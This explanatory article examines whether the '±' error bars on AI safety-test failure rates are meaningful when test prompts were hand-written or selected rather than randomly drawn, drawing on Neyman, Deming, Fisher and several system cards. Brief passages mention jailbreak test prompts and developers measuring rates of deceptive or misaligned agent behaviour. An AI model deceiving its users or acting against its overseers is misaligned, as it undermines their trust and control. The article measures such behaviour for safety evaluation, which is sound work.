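# Are confidence intervals on a model's failure rate justified when the test prompts were not randomly sampled?

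## What does the "±" on a reported failure rate claim?

Developers of large language models test them for safety before release. In many of these tests, an evaluator sends the model a set of prompts, grades each response, and reports a failure rate, which is the share of prompts, or of answers to them, on which the model does what the test counts as a failure. Depending on the test, a failure may be helping with a dangerous request or refusing to answer a harmless question. Developers publish these rates in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, and often add a second number after a "±" sign.

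In an opinion poll of a thousand randomly chosen voters, the "±" expresses how much the result would vary if the pollster drew other random samples of the same size. Safety evaluators seldom pick prompts at random. People write them, language models generate them to order, and engineers save the ones that earlier models handled badly. Usually nobody has defined a population from which the prompts could be a sample. The pollster's formula still produces a "±" from such data, but it is far from obvious what that number describes.

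Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, contains a typical example. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, one request per conversation, and counted the responses that did not facilitate the harm. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer puts ahead of the user's message), the harmless response rate was 94.67% (± 0.73%), which is a failure rate of 5.33% ± 0.73 percentage points. With the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer site, claude.ai, the harmless response rate rose to 99.53% (± 0.08%).

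A reader who takes the first figure at face value will assume that the true rate lies between 93.94% and 95.40%. How confident they can be in that range, and what "true rate" refers to, depend on some definitions.

### The standard error and the confidence interval

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, under a stated chance process. For a failure rate, the usual process is one in which each prompt has the same probability p of producing a failure and the outcome on one prompt doesn't affect the outcome on any other.

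The formula follows in a few steps. Score a failure as 1 and anything else as 0, so that the average score is p. A score of 1 turns up with probability p and misses the average by 1 − p. A score of 0 turns up with probability 1 − p and misses it by p. The variance, which is the average squared miss, is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Variances of independent scores add, so the number of failures in n prompts has variance np(1 − p). The failure rate is that number divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n². This leaves p(1 − p)/n, and a square root returns it to the scale of the rate:

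standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

Evaluators do not know p, so they use the observed rate instead. If a model fails on 20 of 400 prompts, the observed rate is 5% and the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/400), or about 1.1 percentage points. Four times as many prompts would halve the standard error.

A confidence interval is a range from a procedure that would contain the target in a stated share of repetitions of the chance process. The target is the quantity the interval is meant to estimate, such as the failure rate on a week of user traffic. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, because the bell-shaped normal distribution has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The normal distribution is used because, by the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores follows it closely. For the 400 prompts,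 the interval runs from about 2.9% to 7.1%.

The coverage of an interval procedure is the share of repetitions in which the interval contains the target. The actual coverage of a procedure labeled 95% may be 95% or lower.

### One standard error or a 95% interval?

Some reports use "±" for one standard error and others for a 95% confidence interval, which is about twice as wide. Ian Arawjo, who studies AI evaluation at the Université de Montréal, complains about this in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. A bar of one standard error captures the true value only about 68% of the time, but viewers tend to assume it almost always does. By Arawjo's account, most of the error bars that AI companies publish are standard errors, and most lack a clear label. One benchmark company labels its bars only as a "range". Anthropic has said that some of its bars came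 from bootstrap sampling, which resamples the data by computer, without stating whether they showed a standard error or an interval. The one report Arawjo found with properly labelled 95% intervals came from the evaluation group METR.

The harmlessness table for Claude Fable 5.1 has the same gap. Anthropic does not define the "±" or give the number of prompts in the table, its caption or the text beside it. If ±0.73 is half the width of a 95% interval, the failure rate's interval is 4.6% to 6.1%. If it is one standard error, the 95% interval is 3.9% to 6.8%.

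Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, lists a refusal rate of 0.12% (± 0.15%) for the model Claude Fable 5 on harmless questions about child safety. That range starts at −0.03%, but a range of one standard error on either side of an observed failure rate can't go below zero. When exactly one of n prompts fails, the observed rate is 1/n and the formula gives a standard error slightly below 1/n. With more failures, the standard error is a smaller fraction of the rate. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, so it does go below zero when the test finds one, two or three failures. The ± in that entry is therefore probably a 95% half-width, and the same probably holds for the other entries in these cards, though this is an inference because the caption doesn't define the ±.

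A reader also cannot work out whether Anthropic used the simple formula for every figure. Under that formula, the rate and the "±" together imply a number of responses. If the "±" marks a 95% interval, 94.67% (± 0.73%) implies about 3,600 responses, while the claude.ai figure for the same model in the same evaluation, 99.53% (± 0.08%), implies about 28,000. Either the two runs differed greatly in size, or Anthropic used a different formula for at least one of them, perhaps one that allows for related prompts. Without knowing which, a reader cannot tell what kind of chance the "±" is supposed to measure.

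### What the 95% describes

Any one 95% confidence interval either contains the true value or does not. The 95% describes the procedure: under repeated sampling, 95% of the computed intervals will contain the true value. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) give this standard definition in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* and contrast it with the credible interval, a range that has a stated probability of containing the true value, in the judgment of someone who has seen the data. People commonly mistake confidence intervals for credible intervals.

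Arawjo acknowledges the distinction between confidence and credible intervals in a footnote but calls it "largely irrelevant for practical decision-making", since the two tend to be nearly the same for large datasets. That is reasonable for a poll, but it overlooks a problem with safety tests. A confidence interval requires a repeatable process, and a set of handwritten prompts may not come from one. If the two intervals agree, a person might still be justified in using the credible interval, but they would need to argue for it from their beliefs, because nobody carried out the sampling procedure that would justify a confidence interval.

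Anthropic could repeat the test of Claude Fable 5.1 in several ways. It could send the same requests again, and a few responses would change because language models usually pick their words with some randomness. It could commission a fresh set of requests, in which case the result would also depend on who wrote them and with what instructions. Or it could draw requests at random from a log of real conversations. The failure rate would vary by a different amount under each method. Suppose the model that failed on 20 of 400 prompts always gives the same answer to the same prompt. If the test is repeated on those 400 prompts, the rate is 5% every time. If 400 new prompts are drawn at random from a large population in which 5% cause failures, the rate varies with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. The formula gives 1.1 in both cases because it uses only the failure rate and the number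 of prompts, which don't indicate which kind of repetition the evaluator means.

Readers can sometimes work out the assumptions behind a margin of error from the published figures. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 has a harmless response rate of 98.45% (± 0.46%) in its standard mode and 99.06% (± 0.36%) in a mode where it reasons for longer first. The overall rate is 98.76% (± 0.29%). Averaging the two rates and treating their chance errors as independent gives exactly that 0.29, and the same calculation reproduces the overall figure for the older Claude Opus 4. Treating the errors as independent is correct if each mode received its own random batch of prompts. If both modes received the same prompts, a different selection would probably have pushed both rates in the same direction, and 0.29 is too small to reflect how much the overall rate might change with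 new prompts.

### How safety prompts come about

Anthropic explains in some detail how it makes its longer tests, in which a simulated user tries over several turns to steer the model toward something harmful. Policy experts on its staff specify the user's persona, objectives and tactics, and another model, Claude Opus 4.6, generates the user's side of the conversation. A new test on influence operations, such as networks of fictitious citizens on social media, has sixteen of these scenarios, each used to generate ten conversations. The 160 conversations therefore cover only sixteen scenarios, which were chosen by expert judgement about which threats deserve a test, not by random sampling.

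OpenAI draws many of its test prompts from earlier failures. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports scores on Production Benchmarks, a collection of conversations modelled on difficult examples from real use. OpenAI built the collection around cases in which its existing models did not yet respond ideally, and it states that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." Testing on hard cases is useful because older tests had become so easy that every new model scored near the top, and a developer learns more from the cases that still go wrong. But the resulting failure rate depends on how hard the collectors searched for difficult cases.

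The previous generation's card shows how much that can matter. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 produced acceptable responses to 82.2% of the harassment prompts in the Production Benchmarks, a failure rate of 17.8%. OpenAI also took conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, had GPT-5.5 write a new final response for each, and graded the results automatically. It estimated from these that about 0.056% of conversation turns would count as potential violations of its harassment policy. The first rate is more than 300 times the second. They are not strictly comparable, since the units and the grading differ, and OpenAI calls the second method experimental and sometimes significantly biased. Even so, a reader could not anticipate a gap that large from an ordinary "±" on either figure.

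OpenAI reports the Production Benchmarks scores for GPT-5.5 without intervals, but says that the declines from the previous model are not statistically significant in most categories. That claim assumes a chance process just as an interval does. In the standard theory, as Bowyer and colleagues explain, a difference is significant exactly when the matching confidence interval for it excludes zero.

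The card for GPT-6 Astra gives labeled 95% confidence intervals in one place, for a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to talk a model out of its safety training. Attacker models wrote these prompts, with instructions to defeat past GPT models, and OpenAI warns that the older models' results do not represent performance on real traffic. One could run the attackers again with the same instructions and collect a new batch, so the interval might describe the refusal rate over all the prompts those attackers tend to write. That would hold only if the test set was an unfiltered batch, and OpenAI says it assembled a fixed set of "challenging" prompts, so the prompts may have been selected.

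Most of the prompts described above form what statisticians call convenience sets, meaning that someone wrote, gathered or filtered them without random selection from a defined population. The exception is OpenAI's attempt to reproduce ordinary traffic.

### Whether the arithmetic suits the data

Two complaints about error bars in AI evaluation are easy to confuse. One is that evaluators use the wrong formula for their data. The other is that no formula could be right, because the data did not come from the kind of chance process the formula describes. The first has had much more attention and has good remedies.

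Bowyer and colleagues make the first complaint, which is about the interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem and so needs plenty of data. They note that benchmarks of tens or hundreds of questions are now common because expert-made questions cost so much. To test the interval at that scale, they drew 100 values for a model's true success rate, evenly spread between 0 and 1. For each value, they simulated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They knew the true rate behind each of these 80,000 artificial evaluations, so they could count how often an interval contained it.

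With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value in only 92.5% of evaluations, and coverage was lower with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals also had less than 95% coverage.

The usual interval breaks down when the observed failure rate is at or near 0% or 100%. If a model never fails on 20 questions, the observed rate is 0, p(1 − p) is 0, and the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that the model cannot fail. If it fails once or twice, the interval extends below zero. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in real results from a 20-question test of tool use. Anthropic's tables have the same problems. The refusal rate of 0.12% (± 0.15%) has a lower limit below zero, and Claude Fable 5.1's harmless rate on child-safety requests at claude.ai, 99.98% (± 0.05%), has an upper limit above 100%. Scores of 0% and 100% in the same tables have no "±", which makes the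 100% look like the most certain number to a casual reader.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements, the Wilson interval (1927) and a Bayesian credible interval that treats every failure rate as equally likely before testing. The Wilson interval contains every failure rate p for which the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated from p instead of from the observed rate. After no failures in 100 prompts, it runs from 0 to about 3.7%, while the usual formula gives an interval of zero width. In the simulation, both replacements had close to the right coverage even at the smallest sample sizes, and both take a line or two of code.

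Using the Wilson interval in a system card would change little for a rate that is neither very low nor very high, measured on a decent number of prompts. With 20 failures in 400, the Wilson interval is 3.3% to 7.6%, while the usual formula gives 2.9% to 7.1%. The correction matters for near-perfect scores, which are common in safety tests, and for small tests. Claude Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 60% (± 14%) of the extended conversations about suicide and self-harm. If the ± is a 95% interval, the usual formula implies about fifty conversations.

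### Whether there is a chance process to describe

Bowyer and colleagues assume that evaluations should carry error bars and ask how best to compute them. In their simulation, a computer generated every outcome independently from a known probability, so they could count how often an interval contained the true value. They show that the Wilson interval has the right coverage when results arise this way. Results don't arise this way when policy experts write the prompts or an engineer searches the logs for conversations that went wrong. An evaluator who replaces the usual formula with Wilson's in these cases will get limits that stay between 0 and 100%, but the interval still relies on a random draw that never took place.

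Using more prompts does not make up for the lack of random sampling either. It does reduce the faults that Bowyer and colleagues document, and with thousands of prompts the arithmetic behind the usual interval is sound. But if the collectors favoured prompts on which models fail, ten times as many prompts collected in the same way will give a much narrower interval around a rate that is just as far from the rate on ordinary traffic.

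Whether a "±" is justified therefore depends on what it refers to, and in a figure like 94.67% (± 0.73%) it could refer to at least three things.

The "±" may describe uncertainty about the fixed-set rate, which is the failure rate the model would show on exactly these prompts if each were run very many times. The choice of prompts then adds no uncertainty, because the claim covers no other prompts. Any uncertainty comes from variation in the model's answers when the same prompt is run again.

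It may instead be a defined population, meaning a collection of prompts that someone could in principle list, such as all the requests users sent in a given week. That collection has a definite failure rate, which a sample can estimate. OpenAI's figure of 0.056% is roughly this sort of estimate.

Or the target may be "prompts like these", meaning harmful requests in general, of the kind that the 16 policy areas and seven languages represent. Most readers of a system card probably interpret the number this way, since nobody outside the company has much interest in one private list of requests, and Anthropic itself revises the list between cards. This target is also the hardest of the three to define, because no one can list the prompts that are like these or say how often each would occur. An interval about them has to assume an imaginary population from which the real prompts might have come.

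## Why does drawing prompts at random justify an interval?

A confidence interval is best justified when the target is the failure rate on a definite list of prompts and the evaluator draws some of them at random. The reasoning comes from survey statistics. Neyman (1934) coined the term "confidence interval" in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, while working out how to learn about a whole population from a sample. He had in mind the inhabitants of a country or town, but the argument works for any finite population, meaning one that can be listed in full, such as a log of conversations with a chatbot.

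Statisticians call the approach design-based inference because its only source of chance is the known random procedure that selected the sample. According to *Sample survey theory and methods*, a review published by Statistics Canada, Neyman's paper laid the foundations for this approach.

### A draw from a fixed list

Take a list of five prompts, A to E, and a model that fails on A and B only. The failure rate on the list is 40%. Design-based inference treats these outcomes as fixed, much as a pollster treats each voter's age as fixed on the day of the poll. (The randomness in a model's answers is a separate source of uncertainty.)

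An evaluator who can run only two prompts writes the five letters on slips of paper and draws two from a hat. The ten possible pairs are equally likely. The pair A and B gives a failure rate of 100%, six pairs contain one failing prompt and give 50%, and three pairs contain none and give 0%. The average over the ten pairs is (100 + 6 × 50 + 3 × 0)/10 = 40%, which is the failure rate on the full list. The rate differs from 40% by 60 points for one pair, by 10 points for six pairs and by 40 points for three pairs, so the average squared difference is (3,600 + 600 + 4,800)/10 = 900. The standard error is the square root of 900, or 30 percentage points.

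The same counting works for a list of any length. Suppose the list has N prompts, the evaluator draws n of them at random, and the model fails on a share P of the list. Each prompt has an n/N chance of being drawn. The list contains NP failing prompts, so a sample contains nP of them on average, which is a failure rate of P.

For the variance, score each failing prompt 1 if the draw selects it and 0 if not. Such a score has variance (n/N)(1 − n/N). The scores are not independent, because the prompts compete for the same n places and selecting one makes the others slightly less likely to get in. For any two prompts, this contributes a covariance of −(n/N)(1 − n/N)/(N − 1). Adding the variances and covariances over all the failing prompts, and dividing by n² to get from a count to a rate, gives

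variance = [P(1 − P)/n] × [(N − n)/(N − 1)].

For the five prompts this is (0.24/2) × (3/4) = 0.09. Its square root is 0.3, which matches the 30 points found by listing the pairs. The first factor is the textbook formula. The second is close to 1 whenever the list is much longer than the sample.

Unlike the textbook derivation, this one does not assume that all prompts are equally likely to produce a failure or that their outcomes are independent. Suppose one user pasted the same request into a chatbot 600 times and the model failed every time. Treating those 600 conversations as independent events would be badly wrong. But each of them is as likely to be drawn from the log as any other conversation, and the variance depends on how many failures the log contains, not on who caused them. The formula does require the evaluator to draw conversations individually. Drawing users at random and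 taking everything each one wrote would require a different formula, though the draw would still be the only source of chance.

The evaluator does not need to make assumptions about the prompts because they created the chance process. They wrote the code that selected the conversations, so they know each one had the same probability of selection, and an auditor could check the code.

### From the draw to the interval

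Suppose an evaluator draws 2,000 conversations at random from a log of one million, has the model answer each, and finds 30 failures. The estimated failure rate is 1.5%, and the standard error is √(0.015 × 0.985/2,000), or about 0.27 percentage points. The usual 95% interval runs from 0.97% to 2.03%, or between 9,700 and 20,300 failing conversations in the log.

Neyman's construction shows why the 95% holds. For each number of failures the log might contain, an evaluator calculates how many a random draw of 2,000 prompts would tend to find. If the log contained fewer than about 10,000 failures, fewer than 2.5% of all possible draws would find 30 or more. If it contained more than about 21,000, fewer than 2.5% would find 30 or fewer. The interval is the range between those two numbers, or about 1.0% to 2.1% of the log. An interval built this way misses the true number only when the draw is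 among the most unusual 5%, and Neyman notes that this holds "whatever the unknown properties of the population".

The size of the log hardly affects the standard error. Two thousand conversations drawn at random from a log of a hundred million would give the same standard error to two decimal places. But the interval applies only to the failure rate in the log that was sampled.

### Samples chosen by judgement

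In Neyman's time, many statisticians thought a carefully chosen sample was as good as a random one. In 1926, a commission of the International Statistical Institute recommended both methods. Soon afterwards, the Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had to decide which records of the 1921 census to keep, because the original sheets were going to be destroyed. They chose 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the sample matched Italy as a whole on seven characteristics, including the birth rate.

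The sample matched the country on those seven averages, but it often matched poorly on the averages of other characteristics. The spread of values was even further off, including for the seven. Neyman explained that the method works if the quantity of interest has a straight-line relationship with the characteristics used for matching. He plotted average income against the birth rate for the Italian districts, and the relationship was far from straight. An investigator usually can't check the relationship without the extensive survey that the sample was supposed to replace. Neyman accepted that such samples may sometimes give perfect results, but he credited the investigator's intuition and good luck. He wrote that without random variation or random sampling there is "no room for probabilities, for standard errors".

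An evaluator who picks prompts to cover the right policy areas and languages is in the same position as Gini and Galvani. The prompts match real use on the features the evaluator thought of, but may differ on others that affect how often the model fails, such as how indirectly people phrase a harmful request. In *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, the statistician W. Edwards Deming (1975) wrote that when the aim is to estimate how common something is, a sample chosen by judgement is worth no more than "the reputation of the man that signs the report". He reasoned that nothing except that person's judgement can set limits on the error.

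### Unequal chances of selection

A random draw need not give every prompt the same inclusion probability, which is the probability of being selected. An evaluator may want a higher probability for some prompts because failures are rare in ordinary traffic, and a plain random sample consists mostly of harmless conversations about topics such as recipes and spreadsheets.

An evaluator who knows each prompt's inclusion probability, π, can correct for unequal probabilities by counting each failure in the sample 1/π times. The sum of these weights estimates the number of failures on the whole list, and dividing it by N estimates the failure rate. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952. It is right on average because each failing prompt contributes an average of 1 to the total, just as it does to the true count. For example, a failing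 prompt with an inclusion probability of 1/20 adds 20 to the total in an average of one sample out of twenty and nothing in the other nineteen. *Can p-values be meaningfully interpreted without random sampling?* (Hirschauer, Grüner and colleagues, 2020) describes the weight as the number of units in the full population that a sampled unit represents.

Suppose an automatic filter flags 20,000 of the million conversations as sensitive. The evaluator draws 1,000 of the flagged conversations and 1,000 of the rest.

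| Group | In the log | Drawn | Weight | Failures found | Estimated failures in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 980,000 | 1,000 | 980 | 5 | 4,900 |

The weighted estimate is 14,900 failures in a million conversations, or 1.49%. Without the weights, the evaluator would report 505 failures in 2,000, or 25%, which is not the failure rate of the log or of either group.

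Statisticians call this stratified sampling, and they call the groups strata. The standard error comes from applying the variance formula within each group, scaling each result up to the size of its group, and adding them. Here it is about 0.22 points, compared with 0.27 for a simple random sample of 2,000. Almost all of it comes from the unflagged conversations, where one more or one fewer failure would change the estimate by a tenth of a point.

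The evaluator could have reduced the standard error further, to about 0.18 points, by drawing about 250 flagged conversations and 1,750 others. Neyman showed that, for a given total, the error is smallest when the number drawn from each group is proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation within it. To apply this rule, the evaluator needs a rough idea of the failure rates beforehand, which Neyman suggested getting from a small preliminary survey.

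The correction works only if every prompt on the list has some chance of selection, because weighting can't account for a prompt whose inclusion probability is zero. The evaluator must also know each prompt's chance. An engineer who browses the logs and saves whatever looks interesting may give every conversation some chance of ending up in the test, but even the engineer couldn't say what that chance was for any particular conversation, so nobody can compute the weights.

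### When the sample is most of the list

The factor (N − n)/(N − 1) has little effect when the sample is a tiny part of the list, but it matters when the list is short. In practice, statisticians multiply the ordinary standard error by √(1 − n/N), the finite population correction.

If the 2,000 conversations came from a log of only 5,000, the correction would be √(1 − 0.4), or 0.77, and the standard error would fall from 0.27 to about 0.21 points. The evaluator would know the exact outcomes for two fifths of the log, so chance can affect only the estimate for the other 3,000 conversations. Hirschauer and colleagues repeat the advice to apply the correction when a sample contains more than 5% of the population. The correction reduces the standard error by only 2.5% when the sample contains 5% of the population, by 29% when it contains half, and by 50% when it contains three quarters.

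If the evaluator runs all 5,000 conversations, the correction is zero, so the standard error is zero too. Neyman concluded the same from his own formula, writing that when the sample includes the whole population, "the accuracy will be absolute".

Most benchmarks are fixed lists of prompts, and evaluators usually run every prompt on the list. On the design-based view, a complete run has no sampling error, so the interval for the failure rate on that list should have zero width. An evaluator who still reports a "±" must mean something else by it. For example, if the requests behind Anthropic's figure of 94.67% (± 0.73%) were all the requests it had, none were drawn at random, so the 0.73 cannot measure error from a random draw.

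### AI tests that come close

A few evaluators do draw prompts from a defined list. The clearest example is *AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi et al., 2026), which tests how well language models detect money laundering in AMLworld, a large collection of synthetic bank transactions labelled as illicit or legitimate. Each transaction needs its own prompt, and the test portion of one version contains 1,015,669 transactions, of which only 1,251 are illicit. Running a model on all of them is expensive, and a small simple random sample would contain almost no illicit cases.

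Nitarach and colleagues therefore kept all 1,251 illicit transactions, with an inclusion probability of 1. They also kept 363 legitimate transactions that simpler classifiers had found suspicious. They divided the remaining million or so legitimate transactions into three groups by difficulty and drew 2,139 at random from them with known probabilities. This produced a test of 3,753 prompts, each with a Horvitz–Thompson weight.

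The weights make a large difference. A model that calls every transaction illicit is right 33.3% of the time on the 3,753 prompts but only 0.123% of the time on the full list, and the weighted estimate gives the second figure. All seven language models in the study did about as badly. After weighting, the share of their illicit calls that were correct was between 0.94 and 1.03 times the share from calling every transaction illicit.

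Because the full list exists, Nitarach and colleagues could also check the intervals directly. They ran decision-tree classifiers, which need little compute, on every transaction to get their true scores. The score was F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of illicit transactions a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct. They then repeated the random draw 500 times for each of several set-ups and counted how often the nominal 95% interval contained the true score. It did so in 99.6% to 100% of draws, so the intervals were wider than necessary. They were also too wide to be of much use. For the design they released, the average interval was between 27 and 55 points wide. The weights explain much of that width. A legitimate transaction from the three sampled groups stands for about 474 others on average, so three false flags among them imply more than 1,400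 on the full list, which is more than the number of illicit transactions there.

So the interval is valid but wide, and it applies only to a synthetic dataset. Drawing at random doesn't justify extending the result to transfers at a real bank.

To measure deceptive behaviour and disallowed content, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last reply in real conversations. The list here is the recent traffic of the previous model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, or the part of it that OpenAI could use under its privacy policy. OpenAI calls the conversations "broadly representative" of this traffic, but it does not say in its description of the method that it drew them at random, and it gives no inclusion probabilities. If it did draw them at random, the design-based argument applies in full. If someone assembled a set that resembles the traffic in topic and length, the set is closer to the Italian census sample.

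Random drawing would not remove every error. OpenAI also had GPT-5.4 Thinking rewrite its own replies and compared the new replies with the originals users had received. The failure rates differed, although the model and the source of the conversations were the same. OpenAI cites this gap as its reason for warning about bias. One problem it names is the difficulty of reconstructing the context of a real conversation, and it suspects that removing personal details makes some answers look like fabrications. A standard error does not account for these errors, because they would remain even if OpenAI ran its entire log.

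OpenAI applies the same method to its own staff's use of coding agents, which are models that edit files and run programs. It took the opening parts of real work sessions, had GPT-5.5 continue them with a simulator in place of outside tools, and graded the final step for misaligned behaviour. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, it rated 0.01% of cases at level 3 and none at level 4. The list it sampled from was internal traffic from GPT-5.4 Thinking and a pre-final version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI says it used a mixture of the two but doesn't say how it drew the openings. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks and found roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In its summary, OpenAI doesn't say how it selected the tasks.

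Even a perfect random sample would contain few events this rare. At a rate of 0.01%, 54,000 tasks would contain about five cases. At the 0.056% that OpenAI estimated for harassment, 2,000 conversation turns would contain about one violation, and an evaluator would need about 180,000 turns to reduce the standard error to a tenth of that rate. OpenAI rates traditional tests as better for covering severe but rare risks, and simulated deployment as better for showing the range of problems likely to arise in real traffic. Sampling more heavily from conversations that a filter flags, and weighting the results, would combine some of the benefits of both, provided that the filter catches most of the failures.

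### Last month's traffic and next month's

Developers who test a model before releasing it mostly want to know how it will behave after release. They can't determine that from a random sample of last month's log, or even from the whole log.

Deming spent decades on this point. While he was involved in the statistics of the United States census, Deming and Stephan (1941) applied it to the census itself in *On the interpretation of censuses as samples*. A census must be complete to count the population on a given date. But as a basis for decisions, they wrote, a census "is only a sample", since its data come from the past and the decisions concern the future. According to the Deming Cooperative, Deming wrote a 1953 paper to show the consequences of failing to separate these two uses of data.

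In his 1975 paper, Deming defines an enumerative study as one that leads to action on the material in the list, and an analytic study as one that leads to action on the process that produced it. A buyer who tests samples of ore from a ship to decide what the shipload is worth is conducting an enumerative study. A farmer who compares two varieties of wheat to decide which to plant is conducting an analytic study, because the wheat in the trial is already harvested and only future crops matter. Deming's test is whether examining every item on the list would completely answer the question, apart from measurement error. If it would, the study is enumerative, and otherwise it is analytic.

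By this test, "How often would the new model have failed on last month's conversations?" is an enumerative question, and the interval of roughly 1% to 2% from the sample of 2,000 answers it. "How often will it fail next month?" is analytic. Running the new model on all one million conversations would shrink the interval to a point but still wouldn't answer the second question, because new users will arrive, a working jailbreak may spread through a forum, and people will write differently to a model that answers differently. The old log contains no evidence of this last effect, since every follow-up question in it was a response to the old model.

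Deming insisted that no statistical method can extrapolate to conditions outside those of the test. He quotes a letter from a large airline, which promised that nine of its new aircraft would have undergone 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before entering service, and asks how past tests could cover all future conditions. Extrapolation has to rest on knowledge of the subject instead. In one of his own projects, two years of data from a railway showed little relation between the number of loaded cars in a train and the average weight of iron ore per car. The railway's engineers and accountants found this useful because they were confident that the next year would be much the same. Their confidence came from knowing railways, and Deming says statistical theory could not have supplied it.

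The statisticians Gerald Hahn and William Meeker developed the distinction further in *Assumptions for Statistical Inference* (1993). They argued that an interval in an analytic study depends on the assumption that the process will keep behaving as it did during sampling. The calculated width reflects only sampling error, so it is best read as a lower limit on the real uncertainty.

OpenAI has begun to collect knowledge that could support such an assumption. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how the company estimates the rates of known kinds of misbehaviour before release, then takes the same measurements on real traffic afterwards to check the predictions. OpenAI reports that in earlier research it could predict whether a model's true rates would rise very significantly. If it kept a record of such predictions over many releases, the typical size of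 its past errors would be a better guide to next month's error than any standard error from a single log. The record would be a guide only while new releases resembled the old ones.

For analytic questions, Deming often preferred cases chosen by judgement to a random sample. He argued that a random sample of all the world's farmland would be nearly useless for comparing two crop treatments, because it would give one average over every soil and climate and wouldn't show where either treatment was better. An investigator learns more by picking a few very different conditions and assigning the treatments at random within each. This is a reasonable defence of the hard, hand-picked prompts in safety tests, whose purpose is often to find out where a model fails and whether a new version fails less. But Deming cautioned that any probability calculated from such a trial holds only for the conditions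 the investigator chose, and that extending it to others requires an argument from outside the data.

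## Can the prompts be treated as a sample from an imaginary population?

An evaluator who did not draw prompts at random can still assume that they behave like a random sample from an imaginary population, called a superpopulation. Most published error bars for language models depend on this assumption. Miller (2024) makes it explicit in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, asking the reader to suppose that the questions in a test were "drawn at random from a (hypothetical, infinite, unseen) super-population of questions".

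On the design-based view, an evaluator who runs every prompt on a list has no sampling error to report. If the evaluator instead treats the list as a sample from an infinite superpopulation, running the whole list still leaves sampling error, because almost all of the superpopulation remains untested. The textbook standard error then applies without a finite population correction. The target also changes, from the failure rate on the list to the average failure rate over the superpopulation. Miller regards that average as the underlying skill the test is meant to measure. In a safety test, it would be the model's underlying tendency to fail.

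### Miller's framework and NIST's generalized accuracy

Miller's formulas separate two kinds of variation. Let x be the share of answers that would be failures if the model answered a given prompt very many times. A single answer scores 1 or 0, and it differs from x by chance. So x varies from prompt to prompt, and the score varies from answer to answer around x. For an average over n prompts with one answer each,

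variance = [Var(x) + E(σ²)]/n,

where Var(x) is the variance of x across the superpopulation, and E(σ²) is the variance of a single answer to the same prompt, averaged over prompts.

Miller works through a case in which x is evenly spread between 0 and 1. Var(x) is then 1/12 and the average answer variance is 1/6, so the total variance is 1/4. With 400 prompts, the standard error is √(0.25/400), or 2.5 percentage points. Averaging several answers to each prompt shrinks only the 1/6. However many answers the evaluator collects, the standard error stays above √(0.0833/400), or 1.4 points, because of the supposed draw of prompts. If a model always answers a prompt the same way, the answer variance is zero, and the "±" reflects only the imaginary draw.

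The framework leads to useful advice. Miller recommends giving two models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one, because models tend to do badly on the same questions and taking the difference removes this shared variation. Miller also gives a formula for planning a test. In one example, an evaluator needs 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points between two models. Miller suggests that people who create tests use the formula to decide how many questions to commission. But commissioned writers don't draw questions from a superpopulation. Apart from correcting for questions that come in related groups, Miller doesn't argue that the questions they write would resemble such a draw.

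The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted the same target in February 2026. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call it generalized accuracy and define it as performance on all potential test items similar to those in the benchmark. They distinguish it from benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's own items. According to NIST's announcement of the publication, *New Report*, evaluators often report one number without saying which of the two they mean. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, so two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

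Keller and colleagues show that the simple average with its textbook standard error gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy, but they get narrower intervals from a generalized linear mixed model. Such a model usually assigns each AI system an ability and each question a difficulty, and computes the chance of a correct answer from the two. It treats the difficulties as random draws from a distribution, often a bell curve. Keller and colleagues fitted such models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST acknowledges that the method needs more assumptions than a simple average, but says it also provides some ways to check them.

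The definition of generalized accuracy depends on which questions count as "similar" to the ones in the benchmark. Two evaluators who disagree about this are estimating different quantities, even if they have the same data and compute the same interval.

### Fisher's hypothetical infinite population

The idea goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher. In *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (1922), he wrote that the purpose of statistics is to replace a mass of data with a few numbers that hold the relevant information. The statistician does this by constructing a hypothetical infinite population and treating the data as a random sample from it. When someone says that a die has a one-in-six chance of landing on five, Fisher takes them to mean that exactly one sixth of an infinite number of throws would be fives if the die stayed in its original condition. This is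 meaningful even though a real die would wear out.

Fisher saw nothing false in treating any set of independent measurements as a sample from an imaginary population. He wrote that such measurements are a random sample of all the numbers "produced by the same matrix of causal conditions". He concluded that a statistician should ask "Of what population is this a random sample?" rather than whether the data are a random sample.

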